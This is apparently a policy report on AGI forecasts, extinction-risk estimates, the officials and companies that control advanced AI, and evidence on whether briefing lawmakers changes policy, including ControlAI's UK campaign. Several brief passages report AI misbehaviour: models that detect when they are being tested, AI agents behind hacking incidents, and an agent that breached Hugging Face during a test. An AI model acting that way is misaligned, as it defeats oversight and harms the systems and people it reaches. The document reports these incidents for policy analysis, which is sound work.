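| Every 3.5 months | 1.7 years from now | 3.7 years from now |

Two forecasters can expect the same progress on benchmarks but predict AGI four years apart because they set different thresholds for it. They will get the same score on next year's benchmark questions, so the results won't show which threshold is right. The pace still matters, because if progress is twice as fast as they expect, both of their AGI dates will be much too late. A third forecaster might think AGI also needs an ability that no current test measures, such as learning continuously on the job, and then the benchmark trend would not give a date at all.

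Developers may also train models on the same questions that testers later use, which raises test scores without making the models more capable. Sarma and colleagues describe how OpenAI paid for the development of FrontierMath and had access to most of its problems and solutions, which contributing mathematicians learned only when OpenAI announced its results. People's impressions of their own productivity are even less reliable. In a METR trial, experienced programmers believed AI had made them 20% faster when it had made them 19% slower. Anthropic staff recently told METR that their best model made them about twelve times as productive. They could be making a similar mistake, and METR treated their answers as very weak evidence.

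Experts also disagree about how far AI will speed up its own development. In 2025 METR and the Forecasting Research Institute ran a pilot survey of 8 specialists in AI forecasting and 10 superforecasters (METR, 2025). Bengio and colleagues report that the specialists gave a median probability of 20%, and the superforecasters 8%, that six years of AI progress would soon fit into two. That would require progress at three times the old rate, the top of METR's range for Anthropic in 2026. The question is therefore still open, and eighteen people are too few to show what specialists in general believe.

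Sarma and colleagues rate the growth of computing power, investment in AI and the general shift towards earlier dates as highly robust signals. They give low ratings to forecasts of a specific year and of economic effects. These ratings describe how consistent and independent a signal is, not how well it predicts AGI. The shift towards earlier dates may be less independent than it looks, because forecasters often know one another and respond to the same news. Several changed their dates at once in response to METR's November report.

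### Whether governments should use probabilities of extinction

Estimating the chance that AI causes human extinction is harder than predicting when AGI will arrive, because it also requires judgements about what AI would do and whether people could stop it. In the institute's tournament, the middle 90% of estimates for extinction by 2100 ranged from about one in a million to 37%, even excluding seven people who answered zero. The safety leaders who met in 2026 gave a median of 25% for a broader outcome, either extinction or a permanent loss of human power. One of them put extinction alone below 10%. The leaders' predicted AGI dates accounted for only about 6% of the variation in their risk estimates.

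In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the main case against basing policy on estimates of AI extinction risk. They consider three ways to estimate a risk. Insurers can estimate the risk of a car crash from past crashes, but AI has never caused an extinction. Physicists can calculate some risks from well-tested theories, but nobody has such a theory of AI. That leaves personal judgement, and Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a government should not restrict people's freedom because of guesses that reasonable people can reject.

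A good forecasting record would not make these guesses reliable, because forecasters get very little feedback on rare events. Suppose someone gives 300 comparable catastrophes a 1% chance each. If the estimates were right, there would be about a 5% chance that none of them happened. So even 300 cases without a catastrophe would only begin to suggest that the forecaster was too pessimistic, and nobody has 300 cases comparable to AGI.

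This objection applies to low numbers as well as high ones, so a minister who can't rely on the safety leaders' 25% can't rely on the superforecasters' 1% either. Governments still have to decide what to do when nobody can give them a reliable number. Bengio and colleagues call this the evidence dilemma. Acting too early may lock in measures that don't work, whereas waiting for proof may leave people exposed to serious harm.

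The dilemma is less serious for cheap precautions, such as emergency plans and testing AI models, than for an indefinite pause. Before agreeing to a pause, a minister would want to know whether the risk is closer to one in ten or one in a million, and Narayanan and Kapoor's objection still holds for that question.

### What a minister could be told

The *International AI Safety Report* comes closest to a common position. More than 100 experts contributed to it, and over 30 countries and international organisations nominated advisers. Kapoor helped to write it and Narayanan was a senior adviser. It is a reasonable guide to what a wide range of specialists can accept, though Bengio and colleagues do not claim that every contributor agrees with every statement.

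Bengio and colleagues report that AI has improved quickly at mathematics, programming and working without supervision, although it still fails at some tasks that look simple. Most experts expect further improvement but are much less sure how fast it will be. Bengio and colleagues present four scenarios for 2030 that they consider plausible, ranging from almost no further progress to AI that matches people at remote work. The evidence on safety is also weak. Tests before release do not reliably predict how a model will behave in use, and some models can now detect when they are being tested.

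Specialists disagree about how AI will affect people. Some economists expect new jobs to replace the ones AI takes, while others expect lasting falls in employment and wages. Early studies found no effect on overall employment, but some signs of lower demand for young workers in exposed occupations such as writing. Some researchers expect businesses to adopt AI quickly once they see that it is profitable, while others think that reorganising firms and changing regulations will take years whatever AI can do. Experts also disagree about whether AI will ever escape human control. Bengio and colleagues judged that systems could not yet do so, but they used evidence from before December 2025. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, AI agents have been behind several prominent hacking incidents since then.

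A minister's adviser could reasonably write: "AI is improving quickly at work that is easy to check, and over the past two years it has improved faster than most specialists expected. Most expect this to continue, but progress could slow. Credible estimates of when AI will match people at most mental work range from the next few years to the second half of the century. Tests do not reliably show what a new model will do in use. Specialists disagree about AI's effects on jobs and about whether people could lose control of it, and nobody has a reliable way to calculate the chance of extinction."

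The adviser should also check how old the figures are. In February 2026 Bengio and colleagues wrote that AI could complete half-hour programming tasks 80% of the time. By May the task length at that success rate was just over three hours, so a June briefing that used the February figure would have understated it about sixfold.

Elmore could tell a minister that AI is advancing quickly and that its safety tests are poor, and few specialists would contradict her. To justify a pause, she would also have to convince the minister that people might lose control of AI, and specialists disagree about that.

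## Who makes the key decisions and what they already believe

Even a minister who accepted Elmore's whole case could do little to pause AI development unless the leading companies were in her country. Most of them are American, so the US government has more direct power over advanced AI than any other government. Several offices share that power, and company executives can make some of the most important decisions without approval from any of them.

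| Who | What they can do about advanced AI | What they most need to know |
|---|---|---|
| US president | Direct federal agencies, sign or veto bills, negotiate with China | Whether slowing down would cost the US its lead, and whether racing could cost people control of AI |
| US intelligence agencies | Tell the president what rivals are doing | How close Chinese companies are to the best American models |
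| US Commerce Department | License chip exports, test models | What a buyer could build with the chips, and what the tests miss |
| US Congress | Pass laws, fund agencies, summon executives | Which systems and incidents a law has to cover |
| US states | Make developers publish safety plans and report incidents | Whether Congress will override their laws |
| European Commission | Investigate and fine developers, order a model off the EU market | Which models are dangerous enough to justify that |
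| UK government and Parliament | Test models by agreement, pass laws | Whether companies will keep cooperating without a law |
| China's leadership | Direct companies, research and computing power | Whether the US would keep to a limit that both sides accepted |
| AI company executives | Decide what to train and release | Whether their safeguards work and what their rivals will do |

### The president and his advisers

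Donald Trump will be president until January 2029, and some of his influence over AI does not come from any law. Nvidia makes most of the chips developers use to train advanced models. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned on 12 November during a scandal over his relationship with a suspected Chinese intelligence asset. Trump lobbied the board directly, and it reinstated Huang 11 days later, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

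Huang also advises Trump on AI, as does the investor David Sacks, according to AFP's *Trump names national intelligence chief* (2026). Huang has an obvious interest in faster AI growth and looser export restrictions, since both help his company sell more chips. Sacks was Trump's first "AI czar" and now co-chairs the president's science council. He has backed warnings from the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic and the idea of a slowdown, but KUNR's *Trump names national intelligence chief Jay Clayton as new AI czar* (2026) reports that he told the companies to "stop pretending you need anyone else's permission".

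Trump already believes AI is powerful. He prefers to call it "super intelligence" and wants America to lead in it. He resists tighter regulation because he thinks that a slowdown could give Chinese companies an advantage and that law enforcement can deal with people who misuse AI. His reasoning doesn't address the danger Elmore worries about most, which is an AI system that nobody controls, even without deliberate misuse. An adviser who told Trump only that AGI was closer than he thought might give him another reason to hurry.

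### The Super Intelligence Force and the federal agencies

On 4 October Trump put Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, in charge of a new Super Intelligence Force to coordinate the government's work on AI. Clayton oversees the country's intelligence agencies and is the president's main intelligence adviser. He was previously a corporate lawyer, chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission and a federal prosecutor, according to Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?* He has no background in the technology industry.

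The Force's other leaders include the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the head of the federal personnel office. *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) also lists Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. The personnel office could matter more than it seems, because the government struggles to hire people who understand AI.

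The Super Intelligence Force has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities and on what the federal government should do. Its charter, cited in Cybernews' *Trump announces “Super Intelligence Force” to ensure America dominates in AI*, directs it to review how the government learns of breaches and other incidents and recommend better responses "under existing authorities". The Force answers to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles. Anyone who wants to influence its report has until about early February 2027, and will probably do better with a proposal that needs no new law.

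The Force has also told developers of the most advanced models to hire external safety auditors by 31 December, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). Auditors could gain real influence if their findings can delay a release. But the companies agreed to audits in a voluntary accord with Trump in September, so a company that ignored its auditor might anger the president without facing a legal penalty.

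Clayton has publicly rejected a pause because other countries would keep developing AI. He told the Wall Street Journal that "the risk of not being first is high" and that America would be better able to address AI's risks if it were ahead. So he already accepts that AI poses risks, including some that nobody has identified. To change his mind, an adviser would have to show that other countries would stop too, or that being first would not help if the leading system escaped control.

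As intelligence director, Clayton can tell the president that a Chinese company is about to overtake an American one, but he can't order an American company to stop training a model. The Commerce Department has more direct powers. It licenses exports of advanced chips, and its Center for AI Standards and Innovation, formerly the US AI Safety Institute, tests models under agreements with their developers. Hashim and colleagues describe three bills in Congress that would add a regulator inside the department that could block dangerous models.

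The Justice Department now has its own AI task force, which is its main contact with Clayton's group. According to National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force*, the task force's founding memorandum focuses on misuse by foreign states, criminals and fraudsters. It also calls for advice on laws that would promote AI "without burdensome regulation". The task force could prosecute someone who used AI to attack a hospital, but it seems less suited to dealing with an accident.

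The Pentagon buys AI and decides how to use it in war. Its January 2026 strategy states that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Whoever wrote that had heard of the alignment problem and decided that speed mattered more, so another introduction to it is unlikely to change the policy.

### Congress after the midterms

Democrats will take control of both chambers of Congress in January 2027. Lau and colleagues put their majorities at 56 to 44 in the Senate and at least 259 to 173 in the House. They will decide which bills reach a vote and will be able to summon executives and demand documents. House Democratic committee leaders have already asked five AI companies to report safety incidents within 48 hours of detecting them, according to National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?*.

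Passing a law is harder. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, so even a united Democratic party would need four Republicans, and Trump could still veto the result. The day after the election, Hashim (2026) predicted in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* that Congress would pass a strong law on advanced AI in the first few months of 2027. He thought the Republicans' defeat might make Trump change advisers, and that AI companies would soften their opposition to avoid angering a Democratic Congress. National Law Review predicts oversight and narrower measures, and says a comprehensive law may be out of reach unless there is a major incident. The disagreement is largely about how Trump and the Republicans will act, which better forecasts of AI progress would do little to settle.

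It is also unclear whom an advocate should approach in the new Congress. Hakeem Jeffries, the likely House speaker, has not ruled out a special committee on AI, but some incoming committee leaders are lobbying against one to protect their own jurisdiction. In the Senate, Maria Cantwell, who will probably chair the Commerce Committee, wants enforceable safety standards, independent audits before release and mandatory incident reports. For some time at least, a group with one draft bill may have to explain it to several committees.

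Legislators also need technical advice on how to word a bill. Ted Lieu, a Democrat who joins the House leadership in January, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act with a Republican colleague in July, two days after OpenAI disclosed that an agent built on its models had breached the AI platform Hugging Face. The bill would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to slow or shut down a powerful AI system. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that the bill covers only systems that companies offer to others, and excludes incidents during structured testing. The breach began inside a test, with a model that OpenAI had not released, so the bill might not have covered it.

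Lieu has a computer science degree and knows the subject better than most of his colleagues, but his bill still has this gap. An adviser who pointed it out could improve the bill without forecasting anything.

### The states

California and New York have gone further than Congress. California's SB 53 requires the largest developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it in 2025, a year after he vetoed the stricter SB 1047. After the veto, he asked a group of academics to advise him on advanced AI, and their report shaped the new bill. New York's RAISE Act takes a similar approach.

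A company that writes a safety plan for California has little reason to write a different one for Ohio, so persuading one large state can affect what companies do nationally. But a $1 million fine will not deter a company that earns billions, and states can't negotiate with China.

State legislators also have to guess what Congress will do. The July version of the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill, would have stopped states from adding requirements for audits and incident reports. In November one of its sponsors, Lori Trahan, published a revision that would let states keep stricter laws. Democrats will hold 30 governorships, six more than before, so more states may pass their own laws.

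### Brussels, London and Beijing

Under the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can demand information from developers of general-purpose models, test the models and fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover. It can also order a company to withdraw a model from the EU market. That gives it some power over American companies, although a company could keep training a model after withdrawing it from Europe.

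The European Commission has its own AI Office and a scientific panel whose members can formally warn it about dangerous models. It hears far more from industry than from civil society groups or academics. In May 2025 its president, Ursula von der Leyen, said that AI might approach human reasoning within a year, though people had previously expected this around 2050. Most specialists would have given a later date than hers. So at least one very senior official already believed that AI was advancing fast, and the harder task was to decide how the Commission should use its powers.

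The UK government has less power over the largest American companies but unusually good technical advice. Its AI Security Institute, part of the technology department, tests advanced models before and after release, mostly under voluntary agreements. A company could end such an agreement, and only Parliament could make testing compulsory. In its 2024 manifesto, the Labour Party promised binding rules for the developers of the most powerful models, but it put off the bill after winning the election. Ministers had evidently heard the argument for such rules, since they had campaigned on it, but they gave priority to other matters.

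China's leaders can intervene in AI more directly than any Western government can. The Communist Party's top leaders set national priorities, and regulators decide which generative AI services companies may offer to the public. In April 2025 the Politburo, a group of about two dozen senior party officials, held a study session on AI, with a lecture by the engineer Zheng Nanning. Xi Jinping told the members that AI brought unprecedented risks as well as opportunities, and called for systems to give early warning of dangers and respond to emergencies.

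Public speeches are weak evidence of what these leaders believe in private. Xi's remarks show that he has heard about serious risks from AI, but not whether he thinks people could lose control of it or whether he would accept a limit on Chinese companies to prevent that. Western campaigners can rarely ask him directly, so Chinese scientists such as Zheng are probably the best way to reach him.

### Company executives, boards and employees

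The chief executives of AI companies can delay a model without waiting for Congress. Several say they believe the danger from AI is real. Dario Amodei of Anthropic has put the chance that AI's future goes "really, really badly" at 1 in 4, and Elon Musk of xAI has warned of "civilization destruction", according to the Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026).

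AI companies keep building more powerful models partly because each expects the others to continue if it stops. Sacks's advice to stop asking for permission would work if one company's slowdown persuaded the rest to follow. If the others took the lead instead, the company that slowed down would lose its influence over how people build AI. An executive needs to know what her rivals would do, so a better forecast of AGI would help her only if it also convinced them.

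Company boards often can't check their chief executives, though they are supposed to. OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023 and took him back within five days, after nearly all the staff threatened to leave and investors pressed for his return. At Meta, Mark Zuckerberg controls most of the shareholder votes, so the other directors can't remove him. At Anthropic, a separate trust whose members have no financial stake in the company can choose a majority of the directors. A director there who had doubts about a model might have more support, though no serious dispute has publicly tested this.

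Employees may have more influence than directors, because companies can't easily replace them. In the summer of 2026, over 1,000 researchers and engineers at leading AI companies signed an open letter warning that capabilities could soon advance faster than anyone's ability to understand or control the systems. The signers know AI as well as anyone, but they asked the US government to support an international effort to pace development because they did not think their own companies could solve the problem alone.

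Insurers now have little power over AI developers. That could change if Congress passed Trahan's CLAIM Act, which would make developers liable when their systems do things that would be illegal for a person. A developer would then want insurance, and an insurer could ask for better safeguards before selling it.

### What national security practitioners believe

The best evidence about government insiders comes from *AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026), which surveyed 111 national security practitioners and experts between 30 April and 15 July. About 87% of them worked or had worked for the US government, typically for around ten years. They included retired generals and former members of the White House's National Security Council staff.

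The practitioners surveyed already believed that AGI could come soon. Their median best guess was 2032, and 80% expected it by 2035. The survey defined AGI as AI with human-level knowledge and intelligence in all domains. Their median is close to the 2033 that AI safety leaders gave in February and much earlier than the 2050 given by the Forecasting Research Institute's experts, though the three groups used different definitions.

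The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI and the Future of National Security* web page reports that 40% of them saw at least a 5% chance that AI would cause a catastrophe killing at least ten million people by 2050. Of the 56 people who estimated the risk and also said how much of it society should accept, 61% put the risk at or above the limit they gave. Most put the chance of human extinction within 50 years below 1%.

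The sample probably exaggerates how worried the wider security establishment is. The researchers recruited respondents through their professional networks and asked them to suggest others. They sent 350 invitations and paid $150 to anyone who completed the survey. About 85% of respondents already worked on AI's risks or opportunities, and people who find the subject important are more likely to spend up to 50 minutes answering questions about it. The Future of Life Institute, which supported and partnered on the survey, campaigns for a ban on superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it can be built safely. The questions came from the Institute for Security and Technology, with help from the Forecasting Research Institute.

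Respondents thought their colleagues were less well informed than they were. When asked about the biggest gap in the security community's understanding of AI, they most often said the community underestimated the pace of progress. One wrote that "we are fighting the war of 2023 still". If they are right, an average official would have given later dates and lower risk estimates than the respondents did.

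Some of the answers are also hard to reconcile. The median respondent gave a 33% chance that AI would operate outside human control within ten years, but most put the chance that it would kill ten million people by 2050 below 5%. They may have imagined systems that escape control without doing enormous harm, or they may not have compared the two answers. Respondents also disagreed widely about loss of control, with the middle half of estimates running from 15% to 75%.

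The web page misdescribes this number. It states that "33% expected that scenario to occur within 10 years", as if a third of the respondents expected it, but in the full report 33% is the median respondent's probability. An official who read only the web page would probably conclude that two-thirds of these practitioners did not expect people to lose control, which isn't what the survey found.

### What members of Congress have said

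Nobody has asked every member of Congress the same questions about AI. In 2026 a forum writer tried to infer their views by having Anthropic's Claude search for each member's public statements on AI. OpenAI's GPT-4o then scored how seriously members took AGI, how much they worried about a threat to humanity and how much they focused on competition with China.

Only about 20 of the 535 members of Congress appeared to take AGI seriously, split almost equally between the parties. Claude could not find substantial quotes on AI from another 151. The members most concerned about a threat to humanity were mainly Democrats, but members of both parties often discussed AI in terms of China.

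About a third of the members who took AGI seriously worried mainly or only that China would get it first. A campaigner who persuades a legislator that AGI is coming may therefore create another supporter of Clayton's view. Don Beyer, a Democrat, concluded instead that even a one-in-a-thousand chance of human extinction was too large to ignore. He now sponsors one of the three bills that would create a regulator.

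The scores are rough. The writer checked the published quotes and some of the scores, but admitted that AI scoring is noisy and that politicians change their views. At least one member made the list for saying that AI would be among the most consequential technologies of the century, which someone could say without believing in AGI. The method also misses what members say in private. A senator who says nothing publicly about AGI may never have thought about it, or she may expect her colleagues to laugh at her.

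The analysis is also out of date. It covers the Congress elected in 2024, and the writer used a 2025 version of Claude, which predates most of the summer's incidents. Many new members will arrive in January, and Democratic leaders now call AI a priority.

### Why someone with power may not act

An official who does nothing about advanced AI may be stuck at any of several points, and each calls for different help.

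| Where she is stuck | A possible example | What might help |
|---|---|---|
| She has not heard a serious case | Some of the 151 members with no substantial statement on AI | A clear explanation |
| She does not believe it | Security practitioners who told the survey that AGI is not a useful idea for policy | Better evidence or more convincing forecasts |
| She believes it but ranks it low | British ministers who put off their AI bill | Pressure from voters or colleagues |
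| She has no useful action available | Security practitioners who said no process exists for acting on a warning sign | A drafted proposal or new legal powers |

People often mistake other obstacles to government action for a lack of understanding. A commenter under *The Government Knows A.G.I. Is Coming*, a forum post sharing a discussion of the Biden administration's thinking, argued that the US government clearly did not understand AGI, because otherwise it would be rushing to ban or nationalise it. Another replied that a government is too large and divided to know something in the way a person does, since one team may understand AI well while another has barely heard of it. The first commenter's inference also fails for a single official, who might understand the danger perfectly but lack the power to act.

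Suppose that out of 100 officials, 80 have heard a serious case, 40 of those believe it, 8 of the believers rank the issue near the top, and 4 of those have something useful to do and act. If advocates reached the other 20 officials and persuaded them at the same rates, one more would act. Four more would act if advocates instead doubled the share of believers who rank the issue high, or if they gave every official who already ranks it high something useful to do.

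These numbers are invented. If only 10 of the 100 officials had heard the case, reaching the other 90 would do the most good. Based on his own meetings, the head of CeSIA thinks the real figure is closer to 10 in 100. His impression and the survey can both be right, because he was thinking of the most powerful policymakers in the world, while most of the survey's respondents already worked on AI.

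A 2026 poll found that many American voters believe in the danger but rank it low. The online magazine The Argument polled 3,008 registered voters between 29 May and 3 June. Jain reports in *NEW POLL* that 27% thought AI was likely to drive humanity extinct, but only 6% named AI as one of their two most important issues. One in four voters thought extinction likely but did not put AI in their top two.

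So only about 2% of voters held both views. Roughly 7% of those who thought extinction likely ranked AI in their top two issues, compared with about 5% of everyone else. Rounding makes these figures imprecise, but believing that AI would probably kill everyone seems to have made almost no difference to how voters ranked it. Political scientists call this ranking "salience", meaning how much an issue affects how a person acts or votes, as distinct from what they believe about it.

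Some voters may also have told a pollster that extinction was likely without having thought about it much. If so, they don't believe it strongly enough to act on it, and repeating the claim may not help. Jain thinks the danger remains theoretical to people until they see its effects in their own lives. He notes that voters opposed bans on automation in most industries, but not in software engineering or manufacturing, the two most exposed to AI. This fits his explanation, though two industries are weak evidence.

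AI may have mattered more to voters by November. According to Lau and colleagues, an NBC exit poll found that more than half of voters said AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice of candidate. This result isn't directly comparable with the earlier 6% figure for AI's salience, because voters could say yes to the exit poll and still care more about two other issues. The question also included data centres, which many people dislike for reasons unrelated to superintelligence. Hashim thought AI had not decided the election, except in some local races and ballot measures.

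### Whether to start with officials or the public

Elmore would start with the public and expects elites to follow. The head of CeSIA would start with officials and their advisers, and Levin thought advocates could reach both. There is some reason to choose a different audience for different offices, because offices differ in what they can do and who can pressure them.

There is a strong case for briefing unelected officials directly. A Commission official deciding whether to investigate a model needs technical evidence more than a petition, as do Clayton's staff as they write their report. A few well-prepared people can brief a large share of the relevant officials, whereas a national campaign has to reach millions and may not change what the Commission does.

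But a strategy aimed at elites can stall. The security practitioners already expect AGI early and worry about losing control of it, yet they say the government has no way to act on a warning. Some blame slow institutions and a reliance on industry for advice. Another briefing would not give them a larger budget or a new law, and Congress might need public pressure before it provided either.

Elected politicians have more reason to follow the public. AFP says lawmakers face growing pressure from voters to curb or slow AI. In an October survey cited by National Law Review, 66% of registered voters wanted more AI regulation. Hashim reports that in November, campaign groups supporting AI safety won many of their races, while the industry's best-known group lost the only competitive race it entered. He expects members of Congress to fear the industry's money less. This supports Elmore's view that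 politicians listen more readily when they think the public is on their side, though the safety groups also spent heavily and Democrats were winning almost everywhere.

Yet the public may demand something other than what safety campaigners want. In November, voters passed more than 30 local and state measures to restrict data centres. Goldman Sachs warned investors that temporary bans might affect about 45% of the planned growth in American data-centre capacity. Such restrictions could slow AI more than any safety law so far, though many supporters were probably thinking about electricity bills and land. But they would not require anyone to test a model, and they might push companies to build abroad.

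Convincing more voters that AI could cause extinction also looks like a poor way to make AI a higher priority for them, since most of those who already believe it rank other issues higher. Kobe Yank-Jacobs, who discussed The Argument's poll with Jain, feared that only a crisis would change this. Jain compared the situation to the end of the constitutional right to abortion in 2022. Polls had shown beforehand that ending the right would be unpopular, but not how much it would hurt Republicans. A campaigner who accepts the comparison would prepare proposals and supporters before a crisis, and would not expect today's polls to predict how voters will react to one.

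Most large changes in American law need both public pressure and people who can draft the law. If Trump vetoed a bill to license advanced models, Congress could override him with two-thirds of each chamber. With every Democrat in favour, that would take 11 Republican senators and up to 31 Republican representatives. Public pressure might sway some of them, or Trump himself, who can't stand for president again but dislikes seeing his party lose. Someone would still have to write a bill that covers unreleased models.

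## Whether briefing officials and lawmakers changes what they do

In policy areas other than AI, social scientists have tested whether informing officials changes what they do, often by briefing a randomly chosen group and comparing them with the rest. The information did change what some officials did, mostly when the action was easy and they could take it without anyone else's agreement. In the UK, the campaign group ControlAI has briefed well over 100 parliamentarians about superintelligence. Many of them have spoken out, but the law has not changed.

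### Experiments on officials and legislators

The most encouraging experiment took place in Brazil. In *How Research Affects Policy* (2021), the economist Jonas Hjort and three co-authors told randomly chosen mayors about research on a simple policy, sending taxpayers letters to remind them to pay. Municipalities whose mayors got this information were 10 percentage points more likely to send the letters. In a separate experiment, municipal officials were willing to pay to learn the results of policy studies and changed their beliefs when they heard them. The two experiments covered 2,150 municipalities.

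So the information changed what the mayor did in about one town in ten. Some of the other mayors would have sent letters anyway, and others heard the evidence and did nothing. The letters were also about as easy a policy to promote as an advocate could hope for, because they cost little, few people have a reason to lobby against them, and a mayor only has to order her staff to send them.

Officials often fail to act even on evidence they helped to produce. In *Bottlenecks for Evidence Adoption* (2024), Stefano DellaVigna, Woojin Kim and Elizabeth Linos followed up 73 trials in which 30 American cities had tested small changes to their letters and other messages to residents. The cities later adopted the change in only 27% of cases, and strong results did not make adoption much more likely. Whether the city already sent the message mattered most. Cities adopted the change 67% of the time when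 they did, compared with 12% when the message was new.

DellaVigna and his colleagues think inertia explains most of this gap. Staff who already send a letter every year can easily send an improved version, but somebody has to make a new letter part of their job. The researchers did not randomly assign cities to old or new messages, so other differences between the projects may explain some of it.

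Eva Vivalt, the economist planning a trial of whether forecasts change decisions, has also studied how officials' beliefs change. In *How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?* (2023), she and Aidan Coville showed evidence about development programmes to policymakers, practitioners and researchers at workshops run by development banks. People changed their estimates more when the evidence was better than they had expected than when it was worse. They also paid too little attention to how uncertain the evidence was. If ministers treat AI forecasts the same way, they will respond less to bad news than to good news and give too little weight to the forecasts' uncertainty. But officials have a reason to hope that their own programmes work, and they may be more open to a warning about a technology that someone else is building.

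Experiments on American state legislators have had mixed results. In *How Responsive Are Legislators to Policy Information?* (2018), the political scientist Adam Zelizer had staff in one legislature brief members on some bills and not others, at random. Members were more likely to cosponsor a bill (add their names to it as supporters) if they had been briefed on it. In *Is Position-Taking Contagious?* (2019), he found that legislators also took cues from colleagues who had been briefed.

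*The Limits of Lobbying* (2024), a later paper by Zelizer, Camp and Schwam-Baird, reports four experiments in two state legislatures. This time lobbyists approached randomly chosen legislators, and had no detectable effect on the positions those legislators took. A state legislature has few members, so such experiments can easily miss a small effect. The lobbyists may also have been less persuasive than staff would have been, because legislators have more reason to distrust them.

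Legislators sometimes respond to voters rather than to briefings. In *Call Your Legislator* (2015), Daniel Bergan and Richard Cole studied a campaign in which constituents telephoned randomly chosen members of the Michigan legislature about an anti-bullying bill. The calls made a member about 12 percentage points more likely to support the bill.

Officials in these studies seem most likely to act when they control the decision, when acting is easy, and when the new measure fits something their office already does. It may also help if the information is new to them and comes from a person they trust, though there is less evidence for that. A mayor who hears about reminder letters meets most of these conditions. A backbench MP who hears about superintelligence can easily sign a statement, but she can't regulate AI companies by herself, and no British regulator has that job yet.

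### How ControlAI found its supporters

ControlAI wants governments to prohibit the development of superintelligence. García Martínez leads its work in the UK and gives the fullest account of it in *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*. Between September 2024 and February 2026 she gave 140 introductory briefings, usually with a colleague. Members of the House of Commons received 42% of them and members of the House of Lords 35%. Nearly all the rest went to members of the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. At 14 briefings she met only staff.

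She asked each parliamentarian to support a short public statement. Its signatories point out that Nobel Prize winners, AI scientists and company leaders have called the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. They describe superintelligence as a danger to national and global security, and ask the government to introduce the binding rules it has promised for the most powerful AI systems.

The statement doesn't forecast when superintelligence will arrive. ControlAI won signatures for it by citing people whom politicians respect, which supports Levin's remark that advocates can reach elites without statistical models of timelines. The visible pace of AI development may still have helped, since García Martínez thinks it made the issue feel more immediate to parliamentarians. The statement also asks for less than ControlAI wants, and García Martínez and her colleagues moved on to the case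 for a prohibition as parliamentarians learned more about the subject.

When she first showed the statement to MPs and their staff, they told her that nobody would sign anything containing the word "extinction". She kept the word, and over 100 parliamentarians had signed by February 2026. People who knew Parliament well had badly misjudged what its members would accept, so advocates should be slow to soften their message after a few discouraging conversations. A milder statement might still have attracted more parliamentarians.

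ControlAI had no contacts in Parliament when it started. The first ten or so signatures took the most work, because early signatories had no colleagues to point to and were taking a bigger risk. Support then grew steadily to 40 or 50 signatures as the team gave more briefings. After that, supporters began introducing the team to their colleagues, meetings became easier to get, and more constituents wrote to their MPs.

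García Martínez asks for public signatures because the aim is to create common knowledge. Zelizer's finding that legislators take cues from one another makes her explanation for the faster growth more plausible. García Martínez also found that a lawmaker's party mattered less to how a meeting went than other things, such as a background in computer science or an interest in environmental problems.

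Recruitment seems to have slowed in 2026. ControlAI passed 100 signatories in December 2025, about a year after it began systematically approaching parliamentarians, so it had gained roughly eight a month. Andrea (2026), writing for ControlAI, put the total at over 110 by the end of January. By 5 May it was 125, a gain of at most about five a month since January. Fortune (2026) reported "more than 125" at the end of July, and Alex Sobel, a Labour MP and signatory, still gave the total as over 125 in September.

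These totals are rounded, and the team may have shifted from collecting signatures to working on legislation. It may also have reached most of the parliamentarians who were willing to sign. If so, the next hundred signatures will be harder to get, even with colleagues making introductions.

### How impressive the signatures are

lgonza and a co-author wrote the most detailed assessment of the campaign, comparing it with eight other British campaigns. They belong to Torchbearer Community, a group that collaborates with ControlAI and that some ControlAI staff helped found. ControlAI supplied some of their data and commented on a draft. They disclose all of this, but the assessment is not independent.

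lgonza reports that about 48.5% of the politicians who met ControlAI without already supporting the cause went on to sign. Roughly three full-time staff did the parliamentary work. Between them they put in about four years of work in the first sixteen months, or one year for every 31 signatures.

The 48.5% rate leaves out anyone who signed without a meeting. ControlAI had held a little over 160 meetings by May, so if all of them counted towards the rate, about 78 people signed after a meeting and 47 signed without one. Some of those 47 probably heard about the campaign from colleagues, as García Martínez believes. Supporters in the UK also sent politicians over 10,000 emails, but lgonza credits these with only five to ten signatures. The emails seem to have had much less effect than the telephone calls in Michigan, perhaps because emails from a campaign's website are easy to send and to ignore.

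Nobody knows how many of the 78 signed because of the briefing. A peer who agrees to discuss human extinction with a group she has never heard of is probably more interested in AI than most of her colleagues, and she might have signed if she had only been sent a letter. Without a comparison group, no one can distinguish her from a peer who arrived sceptical and changed her mind.

ControlAI could still create a comparison group by inviting a random half of the MPs it has not yet approached to a briefing now and the other half in six months. It could then compare what the two halves say and do during those six months. MPs talk to one another, so some of the effect would spread to the second half. The comparison would therefore slightly understate the effect of briefings, but it would still be much more informative than a conversion rate.

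lgonza concludes that ControlAI recruited parliamentarians at or near the fastest rate of any campaign in the comparison. That depends on who counts. Of the 125 signatories, 32 sit in the Scottish, Welsh or Northern Irish legislatures, which have no vote on bills at Westminster. The other 93 are split almost equally between the Commons and the Lords. Counting only MPs gives a different picture.

| Campaign | MPs who signed | Time taken | MPs per month |
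|---|---|---|---|
| Friends of the Earth's Big Ask, for a climate law | 412 | 3.5 years | 9.8 |
| People's Pledge, for a referendum on the EU | 87 | 12 months | 7.3 |
| ControlAI, for rules on powerful AI | About 46 | 16 months | 2.9 |
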